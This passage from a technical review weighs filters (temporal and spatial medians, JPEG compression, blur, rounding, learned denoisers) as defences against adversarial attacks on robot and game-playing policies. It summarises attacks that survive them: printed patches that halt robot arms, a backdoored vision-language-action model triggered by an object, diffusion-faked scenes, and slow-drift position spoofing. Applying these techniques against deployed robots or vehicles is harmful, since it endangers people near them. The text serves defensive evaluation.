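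### Why averaging did better on the lander

Mohan and colleagues found that averaging beat the median in five of the six LunarLander tests with DQN or SAC. Their attacks changed every observation, so all five readings in each median window were corrupted and the median's guarantee never applied. They inferred from the scores that the perturbations were not isolated outliers, but this already followed from the design of the attacks.

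The perturbation budget also kept every error small, so no reading differed from its neighbours by enough for the median to reject it. The median had the longer lag as well. Three conditions favoured the median in Jiang's experiments: most predictions were usually clean, the policy could turn small perturbations into large errors, and the mean and the median combined the same predictions.

The two sets of results therefore agree with the calculations for simple signals, but they do not show how much each condition contributed. An experiment on the lander would separate the effects of the number of corrupted observations, the size of the corruption and the filter lag if it used the same window for both filters and corrupted one observation in five, first by a small amount and then by a large one.

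Sparse corruption sometimes does so little damage that a filter has little to repair. In the ARB4WM benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, attacking every sixth camera frame lowered the Dreamer agent's score only to 0.963, compared with 0.966 for random noise on the same schedule. Jiang's attacks did more harm partly because they hit several queries in a row, and each corrupt query supplied predictions for the next 15 steps.

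## Tests on robots that act from camera images

Many robot policies take camera images instead of short lists of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains about 150,000 numbers, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. A filter can therefore discard much of the detail and leave the objects recognisable, which helps explain why rounding reduced the performance of Luu and colleagues' Atari policies so little.

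Attackers can also use printed patches when the observations are camera images. A patch covers few pixels but can change them by any amount and stay in view at every step.

### Four image filters

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, generally with larger steps for the finer ones. Lowering the quality setting, which ranges from 1 to 100, makes the rounding coarser. The policy receives the decompressed image.

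Bit-depth reduction is quantisation applied to every pixel. With 3 bits, each colour value has eight levels, about 36 of the original 256 apart.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation in pixels sets the strength of the blur. The averaging removes fine patterns and keeps broad ones, but it also makes the edges of objects less sharp.

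A spatial median filter over a small square of pixels removes isolated wrong pixels and keeps edges sharp. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest entry that applied one to the inputs of image classifiers without reducing their accuracy on unattacked images.

*Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses typical settings, with JPEG qualities of 50 to 90, bit depths of 3 to 7, blurs of 0.5 to 2 pixels, and median windows of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels.

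### Small changes to many pixels

Filters can work well against fine pixel changes if the attacker does not expect them. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that operate a computer by choosing where on the screen to click. The attack on one model, OS-Atlas, succeeded 75% of the time without a filter and less than 21% of the time with either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a mild blur. Without an attack, JPEG compression lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 79.3%, and the blur lowered it to 80.8%.

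The main evidence for control tasks comes from the ARB4WM benchmark, in which Zhang and colleagues attacked four Dreamer-type agents on 20 simulated tasks. JPEG compression and spatial median filtering worked best against attackers who didn't know about the defence, but lost more of their benefit than the other defences when the attacker did know. How much the defences reduced performance without an attack depended on the task, because filtering can remove from the image the thin pole that a policy has to balance.

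A median filter with a 3-by-3 window erases an upright pole one pixel wide, because the pole fills at most three of the nine values. A 5-by-5 window also erases a pole two pixels wide, which fills at most ten of the 25 values.

Apart from the Pong test described earlier, there is little evidence on spatial median filters in control. None of the patch studies below applied a median filter to the whole image, and there appear to be no tests of these filters on driving policies.

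### Patches that stay in view

Most of the 2026 patch studies attack vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. The tests usually use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and the tasks in Long take the most steps.

The longer a patch is visible, the more it lowers the success rate. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, tested the model π0.5 on the Long suite, where it completed 54.4% of episodes without a patch. Success fell to 46.8% when a patch appeared in three bursts of ten frames, to 26.0% with ten bursts, and to 12.4% when the patch was always visible.

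A temporal median could remove a single burst of ten perturbed frames, but it would need a window of at least 21 frames and would lag by ten frames. A patch that is always visible acts much like an offset shared by every frame, so a temporal median cannot remove it.

A spatial median has a similar problem. When a 3-by-3 window is centred well inside a patch, all nine of its values are false. When it is centred on a pixel along the patch's edge, six of the nine are false, and clean values outnumber false ones only at the four corners. For clean values to be the majority everywhere in a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, the window would have to be at least 47 pixels wide, a fifth of the image's width. A median that large would also erase many of the objects the robot has to grasp.

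### A patch that compression mostly defeats

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked π0.5 and its predecessor π0, which both produce movements by gradually refining random noise. They placed a patch on the robot's gripper, in view of the wrist camera. For π0, the patch measured 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. They optimised it once, on 696 images from the Spatial suite, and used it unchanged for every task.

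Across 100 episodes per suite, the patch caused π0 to fail 99.8% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. In five episodes that Tae and Lee examined closely, the robot closed its gripper within the first seven steps, long before it could reach the object.

Tae and Lee then compressed the images at five JPEG qualities from 95 down to 10. At quality 75 and above, the patch caused the robot to fail 75 to 100% of the tasks it otherwise completed in the Spatial and Object suites, and 38 to 94% in Goal. At quality 50 and below, the figure was 0 to 12% in all three suites. They place the turning point at a quality of roughly 50 to 60, but they tested no setting between 50 and 75.

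On Long, the patch still caused 16 to 21% of tasks to fail under strong compression, even at quality 10. The optimised pattern may not account for all of these failures. Without a filter, a patch of random colours caused 8.8% of the Long tasks to fail, compared with 0.3 to 5.2% in the other suites, so the longer tasks seem more sensitive to any disturbance.

Without a patch or compression, π0 succeeded in 87% of Long episodes and 97 to 98% of episodes in the other suites. With compression and no patch, the success rate ranged from 71% to 100% across all suites and qualities. Tae and Lee give only this range, so how much compression at quality 50 lowered success is unknown. The lowest figure is a drop of 16 percentage points if it came from Long, and at least 26 if it came from another suite.

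The sharp drop in the attack's success between qualities 75 and 50 fits another of Tae and Lee's findings. They limited how far the patch's pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, could depart from the initial grey. The attack succeeded on at most 8.2% of tasks with a limit of 0.05, and on 97% with a limit of 0.1. Compression may therefore only need to weaken the patch below some threshold.

An informed attacker can try to get back above that threshold. When Tae and Lee included JPEG compression in the optimisation, the patch's success rate at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%. This is still far below its success rate without a filter, but the figure comes from one attack at one quality setting, so it does not show how well the strongest informed attack would do.

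Such an attacker could also enlarge the patch. When Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) enlarged a different patch from 3% to 10% of the image in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, the success rate of the attacked policies fell from 80% to 21%.

### Patches that survive filtering

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made patches that look like ordinary pictures. Their method, DURA, alters a harmless image with a diffusion model. At each step, the model keeps the image looking natural, while the attack changes it to make the robot carry out a chosen action, such as standing still.

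The attacks targeted OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a variant of π0. OpenVLA outputs movements as a sequence of symbols, much as a language model outputs words. Without any patch, OpenVLA failed in about 23% of LIBERO episodes and π0-FAST in about 14%.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, studied an attacker who can observe only the beginning of an episode. In their filter tests, they optimised a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, or 3.5% of the image, on the first 30 frames and left it in place for the rest of the episode. They ran each task 100 times, for 1,000 episodes per suite.

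Both groups report an "attack success rate", which they define as the share of episodes in which the robot fails. The table gives these failure rates, averaged over the four suites.

| Study and policy | Filter | Failure rate with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, OpenVLA | None | 100% |
| | JPEG, quality 10 | 90% |
| | Bit-depth reduction or added noise | 98–100% |
| Han and colleagues, π0-FAST | None | 100% |
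| | JPEG, quality 10 | 100% |
| | Bit-depth reduction or added noise | 98–100% |
| Wang and colleagues, OpenVLA | None | 81.0% |
| | JPEG, quality 60 | 79.2% |
| | Gaussian blur, radius 2 | 80.2% |

The filters changed little. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, for instance, compression raised OpenVLA's success rate only from 19.0% to 20.8%.

Neither group reports how well the robot performs with the filter on and no attack. This matters most for JPEG compression at quality 10, which may cause failures by itself. Some of the remaining 90% failure rate on OpenVLA could come from the filter rather than the patch.

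A second measure suggests that the patches still controlled the robots despite the filters. Han and colleagues counted the share of steps on which the robot carried out the attacker's chosen action, and this share was mostly about the same with the filters as without them. The largest drops came at JPEG quality 10 and at 3 bits, mainly on OpenVLA.

A policy can still work when its camera images are strongly compressed. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tests a backdoor, in which the attacker tampers with a model's training so that it misbehaves whenever a certain object appears. When the images were compressed to JPEG quality 20 or had noise added, the robot still completed about 91 to 95% of tasks with the object absent. With the object present, the attack still worked at least 87% of the time.

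### Why the results differ

JPEG compression at quality 50 stopped one patch almost completely on three suites, quality 60 hardly affected a second patch, and even quality 10 did little to a third patch. These differences more likely come from the size of the patterns in each patch than from the strength of the filter, which can't explain why quality 10, the strongest compression, did less than quality 50.

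At quality 50, JPEG compression with the standard brightness table erases the finest wave pattern in a block if it departs from the average by less than about 12 grey levels. It erases the broadest pattern, a gradual change from one side of the block to the other, only if that pattern departs by less than one level. At quality 10, the limit for the broadest pattern rises to about five levels, which is still too low to remove a clearly visible shape.

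Blur likewise weakens fine patterns much more than coarse ones. With a standard deviation of 2 pixels, it leaves less than 1% of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every four pixels, but 93% in one that repeats every 32.

Tae and Lee optimised the pixels of their patch directly, which often produces fine, noise-like patterns. DURA uses a diffusion model that tends to produce smooth images, and Han and colleagues measured less fine texture in DURA's patches than in those of earlier methods.

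Wang and colleagues also made their patch by optimising pixels directly, yet it remained effective after both filters. If their blur radius is the standard deviation in pixels, as in common image software, the blur removed almost all the fine detail, so most of the patch's effect must have come from broader shapes.

Broad shapes can be very effective as attacks. Lu and colleagues observed that UADA, an attack that many of these studies use for comparison, produces textures that closely resemble a robot gripper. Horiba and colleagues pasted in an ordinary picture of a gripper, with no optimisation. When it appeared in ten bursts, π0.5 succeeded in only 4.4% of episodes, compared with 26.0% under the optimised UADA patch. A filter that preserves enough detail to recognise the robot's real gripper will also preserve a recognisable picture of one.

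Bit-depth reduction has little chance against any visible patch, because a patch can turn a pixel from black to white.

Colour may also matter. JPEG usually stores colour less precisely than brightness, and Tae and Lee found that a grey patch needed about twice the pixel change of a coloured one to succeed. Their coloured patch may therefore have relied on colour detail that compression discards. Testing the grey patch with the same compression would check this.

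The comparison between studies is uncertain because the policies, cameras and patch sizes also differed. Testing all three patches on one policy with the same filters, and reporting clean performance at each setting, would separate these effects.

### Printed patches on real arms

Wang and colleagues also printed a patch 18 centimetres square and mounted it in the workspace of a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, facing an overhead camera. Across 50 trials per condition, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% on a task with a bottle and a pot, and from 58% to 8% on one that involved moving a toy tiger between bowls.

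Han and colleagues used a printed patch to stop another arm in the middle of a task. The arm continued when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

Neither trial included a digital filter, but printing and photographing a patch already blurs its fine detail and shifts its colours. A patch that still works afterwards must rely on features that survive these changes, so it will probably also work after mild digital filtering.

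### Filtering only the suspected region

Two defence papers from late 2026 test other methods instead of simple filters on the whole image. Horiba and colleagues suppress a signal inside the policy when a detector finds a patch, and leave the image unchanged. On π0.5, this raised the success rate from 26.0% to 32.4% when the UADA patch appeared in ten bursts, but lowered it from 12.4% to 9.0% when the patch was always visible.

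*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the patch and filter only that part of the image. It identifies suspicious regions using OpenVLA's attention, the weights the model uses to combine information from different parts of the image. It then tries nine local treatments, including Gaussian blur and a 7-by-7 median filter, and favours those that reduce the attention on the region and make the policy's next action more certain.

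Tests of the method used a UADA patch of 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image, and 240 episodes per defence. Without a patch or a defence, OpenVLA succeeded in 68.8% of episodes.

| Defence | Success with patch |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Blend the suspected region with grey | 37.5% |
| PAD, an earlier patch-removal method | 40.8% |
| Fill the region in from its surroundings | 47.9% |
| Choose among all nine treatments | 52.9% |

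The study does not report results for the blur or the median alone, but it does show that locating the patch is the main difficulty. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the patch with a plain grey square, the undefended robot succeeded in 67.9% of episodes. A defender who found the patch exactly and painted it grey would produce the same images. When the defence blended with grey instead, the robot succeeded in only 37.5%, probably largely because the region it covered often did not match the patch.

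With no patch present, the full defence lowered overall success only from 68.8% to 67.5%, but success on Long fell from 50% to 30%. Each Long figure comes from only 20 episodes, but the loss on long tasks is probably real, because the defence also lowered success on Long by 25 percentage points in tests with two harmless patches, over 60 episodes each. The defence also raised the average computing time per step from 265 to 549 milliseconds.

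## Tests in which the attacker knows the filter

Most of the experiments described so far tested filters against attackers who did not know about the filter. A filter can do well in such a test because it happens to disrupt a perturbation designed for the unfiltered policy, but an attacker who knows about the filter can design a different perturbation.

An attack may alternate in sign because that disturbs the unfiltered policy most. In a test with this attack, a 3-step average removes two thirds of the error, but an attacker who knows the filter would hold the error steady, and the average would remove none of it.

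Attacks designed to make the smallest effective change are especially easy to undo. If a policy switches engines when the angle reading passes zero, and the attacker moves the reading from −0.010 to +0.001, any filter that lowers the result by 0.002 restores the right action. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) argues that the best attacks on image classifiers at the time changed so little that a simple median filter could reverse them. An attacker who knew about the filter would make a larger change within the allowed limit.

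A filter that works against an attacker unaware of it may also work against one who knows about it. In *Latent Representation of Input*, a student project, Poudel (2021) attacked a DQN policy for Pong using the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.003, less than one grey level. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and the attack reduced the average over 20 episodes from 19.75 to −21. Rounding the attacked images to 4 bits raised it to 21. Pong's graphics consist of a few flat colours, and if none of them lies within 0.003 of a rounding boundary, an informed attacker could do little better. A larger budget or a game with shaded graphics would give that attacker more ways to change the rounded image. Poudel tested only an attacker who did not know about the rounding, so the experiment doesn't show how well it works against one who does.

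### How attackers defeated filters on image classifiers

The detector in *Feature Squeezing* runs a classifier on the original image and on filtered copies, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. It rounds pixel values to counter small changes to many pixels, and applies a spatial median filter to counter large changes to a few. In tests with eleven attack methods designed without knowledge of the defence, it detected 98% of the altered images that fooled the classifier on MNIST's handwritten digits and about 85% on two collections of photographs, with false alarms on about 5% of clean images.

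On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the detector caught at least 98% of the successful examples from the Carlini-Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest change that works, but only 21% of those from the much cruder fast gradient sign method. A high average detection rate can therefore mean that most of the attacks in the test were easy to reverse.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the same filters with full knowledge of them. For the spatial median, they treated the filter as part of the classifier and optimised as usual. Rounding gives no useful gradient, so they optimised against the classifier without the rounding step and checked after each step of the search whether the rounded image also fooled the classifier. They repeated the search from several random starts.

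The attacks fooled the classifier on every image in the settings below, so the results are best compared by how much the attacks had to change the image. The table gives this change as an average Euclidean distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit for digits, 3 for photographs) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
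| Spatial median (3 by 3 for digits, 2 by 2 for photographs) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Detector using rounding and a 2-by-2 median | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The spatial median gave no protection. A 5-by-5 median on the digits even made the attack easier, with an average distance of 0.612.

Rounding forced the attacker to make changes 2.8 times larger on the digits and 4.4 times larger on the photographs. Because the altered images still look almost normal, He and colleagues count rounding as defeated. In a control task with a fixed limit on the size of the change, however, an attacker who needs a change several times larger may not be able to stay within the limit.

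The factor of 4.4 is probably too high. An example that evades the combined detector nearly always has to fool the classifier on the rounded copy too, and such examples were found at a distance of only 0.601, so the attack on rounding alone must have missed closer examples. Another method in the same paper, which searches directly among rounded images, found examples at an average distance of 7.49 on the 1-bit digits, twice that of the simpler method. Knowing the filter does not guarantee a strong attack, as the codebook tests by Luu and colleagues also suggested.

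In another test, He and colleagues combined three learned detectors, raising an alarm if any of them did. This increased the distance needed for a successful attack only from 0.11 to 0.18. Examples designed against one detector fooled another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair. Combining defences may therefore also add little protection in the case of Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, who averaged three front ends on a simulated car but tested them against an attacker unaware of the defence.

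An attacker can sometimes get past a filter by running existing attacks at stronger settings. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) did this to the feature-squeezing detector on both digits and photographs, with little visible change to the images.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that this problem went well beyond feature squeezing. Xiao and Zheng (2019) recount in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* that many defences worked mainly by making the gradient hard to compute, an effect known as obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke many of these defences by estimating the gradients in other ways, reducing the accuracy of some classifiers to zero.

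*Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites that work and a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues for the warning that defences remain vulnerable to attacks tailored to them. Its own face recognition tests include PatchZero, a defence that locates an adversarial patch and removes it from the image. Four attacks designed without knowledge of the defence prevented the system from recognising a person in 7% to 58% of cases, and an attack designed with that knowledge did so in 89%.

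Another patch remover, SAC, gave the opposite result. The attack designed with knowledge of SAC succeeded in 65% of cases, while the four designed without it succeeded in 73% to 93%. An attacker who knows about a defence can still use an attack that ignores it, so the attack success rate to use for SAC is the highest one, 93%.

### What a fair test of a control filter includes

In a fair test, the attacker computes each perturbation through the filter and the policy together. This is easy for a 3-step average. A small change to the newest reading o(t) changes the filtered reading y(t) by a third as much, so

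∂𝓛/∂o(t) = (1/3) · ∂𝓛/∂y(t),

where 𝓛 is the loss that the attacker wants to raise. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient, so the factor of a third makes no difference. The informed version simply evaluates the gradient at the averaged observation instead of the raw one, which takes almost no extra computing time.

This attack still targets only the current action, although the false reading stays in the window and shifts the next two averages. Ignoring these later effects can make a test of a median filter useless. A small change to the newest reading moves a 5-step median only if that reading is the median. While a craft descends steadily, the median is the reading from two steps ago, so the gradient for the newest reading is zero. The fast gradient sign method would leave the reading unchanged, and the filter would appear to give perfect protection. But a false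 reading becomes the median two steps later, and its whole error then reaches the policy.

When a filter stores past readings, the attacker needs access to them, including the false ones, and has to choose each perturbation for its effect on later actions as well as the current one. A test that recalculates the filter's window from the true readings gets the gradient wrong.

When the filter rounds observations, the attacker needs a substitute gradient. Luu and colleagues used the straight-through method, a simple case of a technique that replaces the filter with a smooth approximation when the attacker computes the gradient. Xiao and Zheng credit this technique to Athalye and colleagues.

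An attack that uses a stand-in to approximate the filter can fail even if the defence is not strong. Xiao and Zheng protected a classifier with a transformation that repeats the same operation several times. The stand-in attack worked when there were at most two repetitions, but hardly ever with more than four. They present this as robustness, but they also explain that the stand-in's errors accumulate with every repetition, so a better approximation might have succeeded. If a filter stores its own outputs, the stand-in's errors could accumulate in a similar way over time.

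If the filter adds random noise, the gradient for one draw of the noise can be misleading, because the policy will receive a different draw. The attacker should therefore average the gradient over many draws. Kumar and colleagues used 128.

Gradients can fail in many ways, so a test should also include an attacker trained by reinforcement learning with the filter in place and given access to the readings the filter stores.

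Evaluators can catch many broken attacks by comparing results. An attack designed with knowledge of the filter needs more work if it does less damage than one designed without it, as happened in some of the codebook tests. The reward should also collapse when the perturbation budget is very large, because the attacker can then make every state look the same. If the reward stays high, the attack is probably broken.

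### A learned detector and denoiser

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, tested a more elaborate filter against both kinds of attacker. They placed a detector and a denoiser, both networks with memory, in front of the unchanged policy. The detector, trained on normal operation, reconstructs incoming observations and raises an alarm if any number in the latest one differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. The denoiser then replaces that observation with an estimate of the true one.

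This method resembles outlier clipping, but its detector uses all the numbers in the observation together and is trained on how they normally change. To train the denoiser, Xiong and colleagues recorded normal observations and computed attacks on the recordings afterwards, so they didn't have to attack a robot while it was running.

The tests covered five simulated robots, each with one policy trained by PPO and one by TD3, an algorithm whose policies always choose the same action for the same observation. They used four attacks: two based on gradients, one trained by reinforcement learning, and one that plans a harmful sequence of actions and then searches for observations that make the policy take them. The attacker perturbed observations only when the policy's estimate of future reward was low.

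In the informed versions, Xiong and colleagues attacked the detector, denoiser and policy jointly. The table gives the lowest reward under any of the four attacks. The last column gives the lower of the unaware and informed results, calculated from the published percentage changes.

| Robot and policy | Defence, no attack | Attack, no defence | Defence, unaware attacker | Defence, either attacker |
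|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3506 | 267 | 2219 | 2219 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3201 | 217 | 2615 | 2197 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4712 | 187 | 4005 | 4005 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3980 | −38 | 1393 | 1170 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 8935 | 1017 | 8174 | 7694 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7634 | 274 | 3765 | 3765 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5804 | −893 | 2137 | 1774 |
| Ant, PPO | 5538 | −351 | 1042 | 1042 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5438 | 420 | 4042 | 4042 |
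| Humanoid, PPO | 4429 | 396 | 1695 | 1695 |

With the defence in place and no attack, the policies kept 91% to 100% of their original reward, because the detector seldom raised a false alarm. When the attacker did not know about the defence, it raised the lowest reward for all ten policies, though the PPO policies for Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid still lost well over half of their reward.

Knowing the filter seems to have helped attackers very little. It lowered the worst reward for only four of the ten policies, and by at most 17%. For individual attacks, the change in reward ranged from a 28% fall to a 63% rise.

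In 23 of the 40 combinations of policy and attack, the informed version did less damage than the unaware one, which is a reason for doubt. Xiong and colleagues suggest that random steps inside the detector and denoiser hindered the attacker, as did the need to fool the detector and the policy at once. Both explanations are plausible, but a stronger attacker could have overcome these obstacles. The paper does not describe averaging over the random steps, for instance.

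The paper is also inconsistent about the attack on the detector. According to the main text, the attacker reduces the gap between the observation and its reconstruction, which helps avoid an alarm. The formulas in the appendix instead reward the attacker for a larger gap between the reconstruction and the true observation. If the code followed the appendix, the attack may have made an alarm more likely.

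The attackers trained by reinforcement learning did not depend on those gradients. But in five of the ten cases they too did less damage when trained against the defence, perhaps because they needed more training.

A moving average or median filter has no random steps and no separate detector to evade. An informed attacker would therefore face neither of the difficulties that Xiong and colleagues describe, so their results are no reason to expect simple filters to work as well.

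### False observations that look real

All the attacks on that defence were limited to small perturbations. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* drops this limit for camera images and instead requires the false image to look realistic. Its attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model trained to generate the next image from the preceding ones. The attacker steers the model towards an image that will make the policy choose an action with a low estimated reward. A second network keeps the image close to what the simulator could produce.

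SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and edits the current scene, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I continues from the false images already shown, so the policy receives a consistent but imaginary sequence, such as one in which the car has already passed the crossing.

The study tested both versions against five defences. Three train the policy to be robust, and a fourth combines a diffusion-based denoiser with a cautious policy. The fifth, DMBP, is the closest to the filters compared here because it can protect an existing policy. It uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true state from the last few observations. The table gives average scores over ten runs with an attack on every step. AirSim is a driving simulator.

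| Task | No attack | SHIFT-O, no defence | SHIFT-O, DMBP | SHIFT-I, no defence | SHIFT-I, DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −14.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354.0 | −184.8 | −318.0 | −302.0 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

DMBP helped somewhat against edited scenes, but it hardly helped against imaginary sequences except in Freeway. The other four defences did no better on Pong, where each scored −20.8 or lower against SHIFT-I.

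The same denoiser works well against small perturbations. In a separate test with a PPO policy for Pong, projected gradient descent with a budget of one grey level reduced the score to −21.0 without a defence, but the policy scored 20.8 with DMBP. Against SHIFT-I, it scored −20.0 with DMBP. On the simulated highway, where the policy usually scores 22.5, it scored 16.8 with DMBP under a budget-limited attack and 2.5 under SHIFT-I.

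The attacker in this study knows the policy and its defences, but seems to have made little use of its knowledge of the defences. The published formula for steering the image includes the policy and its reward estimates but has no separate term for the denoiser. In Pong, the attack used the same steering strength against DMBP as against the undefended policy. An attack designed around the denoiser might therefore do even more damage.

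The study did not test averages, medians, rounding or compression. A filter that processes only the current image could not restore a missing pedestrian, because nothing in that image shows where the pedestrian was. A median over recent images could restore the pedestrian if most of those images were genuine.

The results for attacks on a quarter of the steps give a rough idea of when this might happen. SHIFT-O sends the true image at all other steps, and DMBP then kept the Freeway score at 31.0. SHIFT-I continues its imaginary sequence between the chosen steps, so genuine images do not return to the window and a median would have no clean majority. Under that attack, the Freeway score with DMBP was 14.6, lower than with an attack on every step.

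### Outlier rules and slow drift

Outlier clipping relies on attacks looking abnormal beside recent readings, so an informed attacker can try to make them look normal. In a related test on Freeway, the SHIFT study measured the difference between consecutive images and flagged an attack if three differences in a row exceeded the usual median by more than five median absolute deviations. This rule caught projected gradient descent with a budget of 15 grey levels, but neither version of SHIFT. A second rule, which adds up small deviations over time to catch gradual changes, also missed both versions.

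This evidence is fairly thin and concerns detecting attacks rather than clipping. The study reports only whether each rule detected an attack, without the share of episodes in which it did so or the rate of false alarms. The limits also came from clean recordings, whereas a clipping filter sets them from recent readings.

For single numbers such as position, slow drift is an equally basic test. Suppose the noise in a sensor has a standard deviation of one unit, and the attacker increases the error by 0.1 units at every step. With a window of five readings, the drift puts the newest reading only about 0.3 units above the median of the stored readings, while the clipping limits are typically two to three units away. The filter therefore clips only slightly more readings than it would without an attack. After 200 steps, the reported position is wrong by 20 units, an error that would have exceeded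 the limits at first if the attacker had introduced it in a single step.

The same reasoning applies to vehicles and drones that reject satellite positions too far from their estimated position. If each accepted reading shifts the estimate, an error that grows slowly enough to be accepted can gradually move it off course. A test that includes only sudden jumps would therefore overstate the protection. Evaluators should also try gradual errors and report how far the vehicle strays before the estimator rejects a reading.

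### What an informed attacker can exploit

A natural next step would be to repeat the RoAd-RL tests with attackers that know the filter. This would be simple for the average, because the attacker would need only the stored readings and the gradient formula above. The gradients of the median and clipping filters are often zero, so an attacker trained by reinforcement learning would be a better choice for those.

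For each defence, the table lists the assumption that an informed attacker can violate. "Unaware only" in the last column means that, in the control experiments discussed here, the attacker did not know about the filter.

| Defence | Assumption | Evidence that it can fail | Informed test in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over time | Errors soon change direction | Calculation: a common offset passes in full | Unaware only |
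| Median over time | Most readings in the window are clean | Calculation: three false readings in five control the output | Unaware only |
| Median over predicted actions | Most predictions are clean, and clean ones agree closely | Jiang's simulated steady push within the clean range lowered success | Partial: the simulated attacker set predictions directly |
| Rounding added after training | Readings lie far from a rounding boundary | He and colleagues fooled image classifiers despite rounding | Unaware only |
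| Rounding used in training | Readings lie far from a rounding boundary | The average gain over plain SAC fell from 31% to about 20% | Yes, by Luu and colleagues, with approximate gradients |
| Outlier clipping | False readings look abnormal | Calculation: slow drift stays inside the limits | Unaware only; SHIFT tested a related detector |
| Spatial median | False pixels are few and isolated | He and colleagues needed no larger changes to fool classifiers | Yes, in ARB4WM |
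| JPEG compression | The attack depends on fine detail | Tae and Lee raised their patch's success from 2% to 28.7% | Yes, by Tae and Lee and in ARB4WM |
| Learned detector and denoiser | Attacked observations differ from normal ones | Informed attacks lowered some rewards by up to 28% | Yes, by Xiong and colleagues, with attacks that were probably weak |
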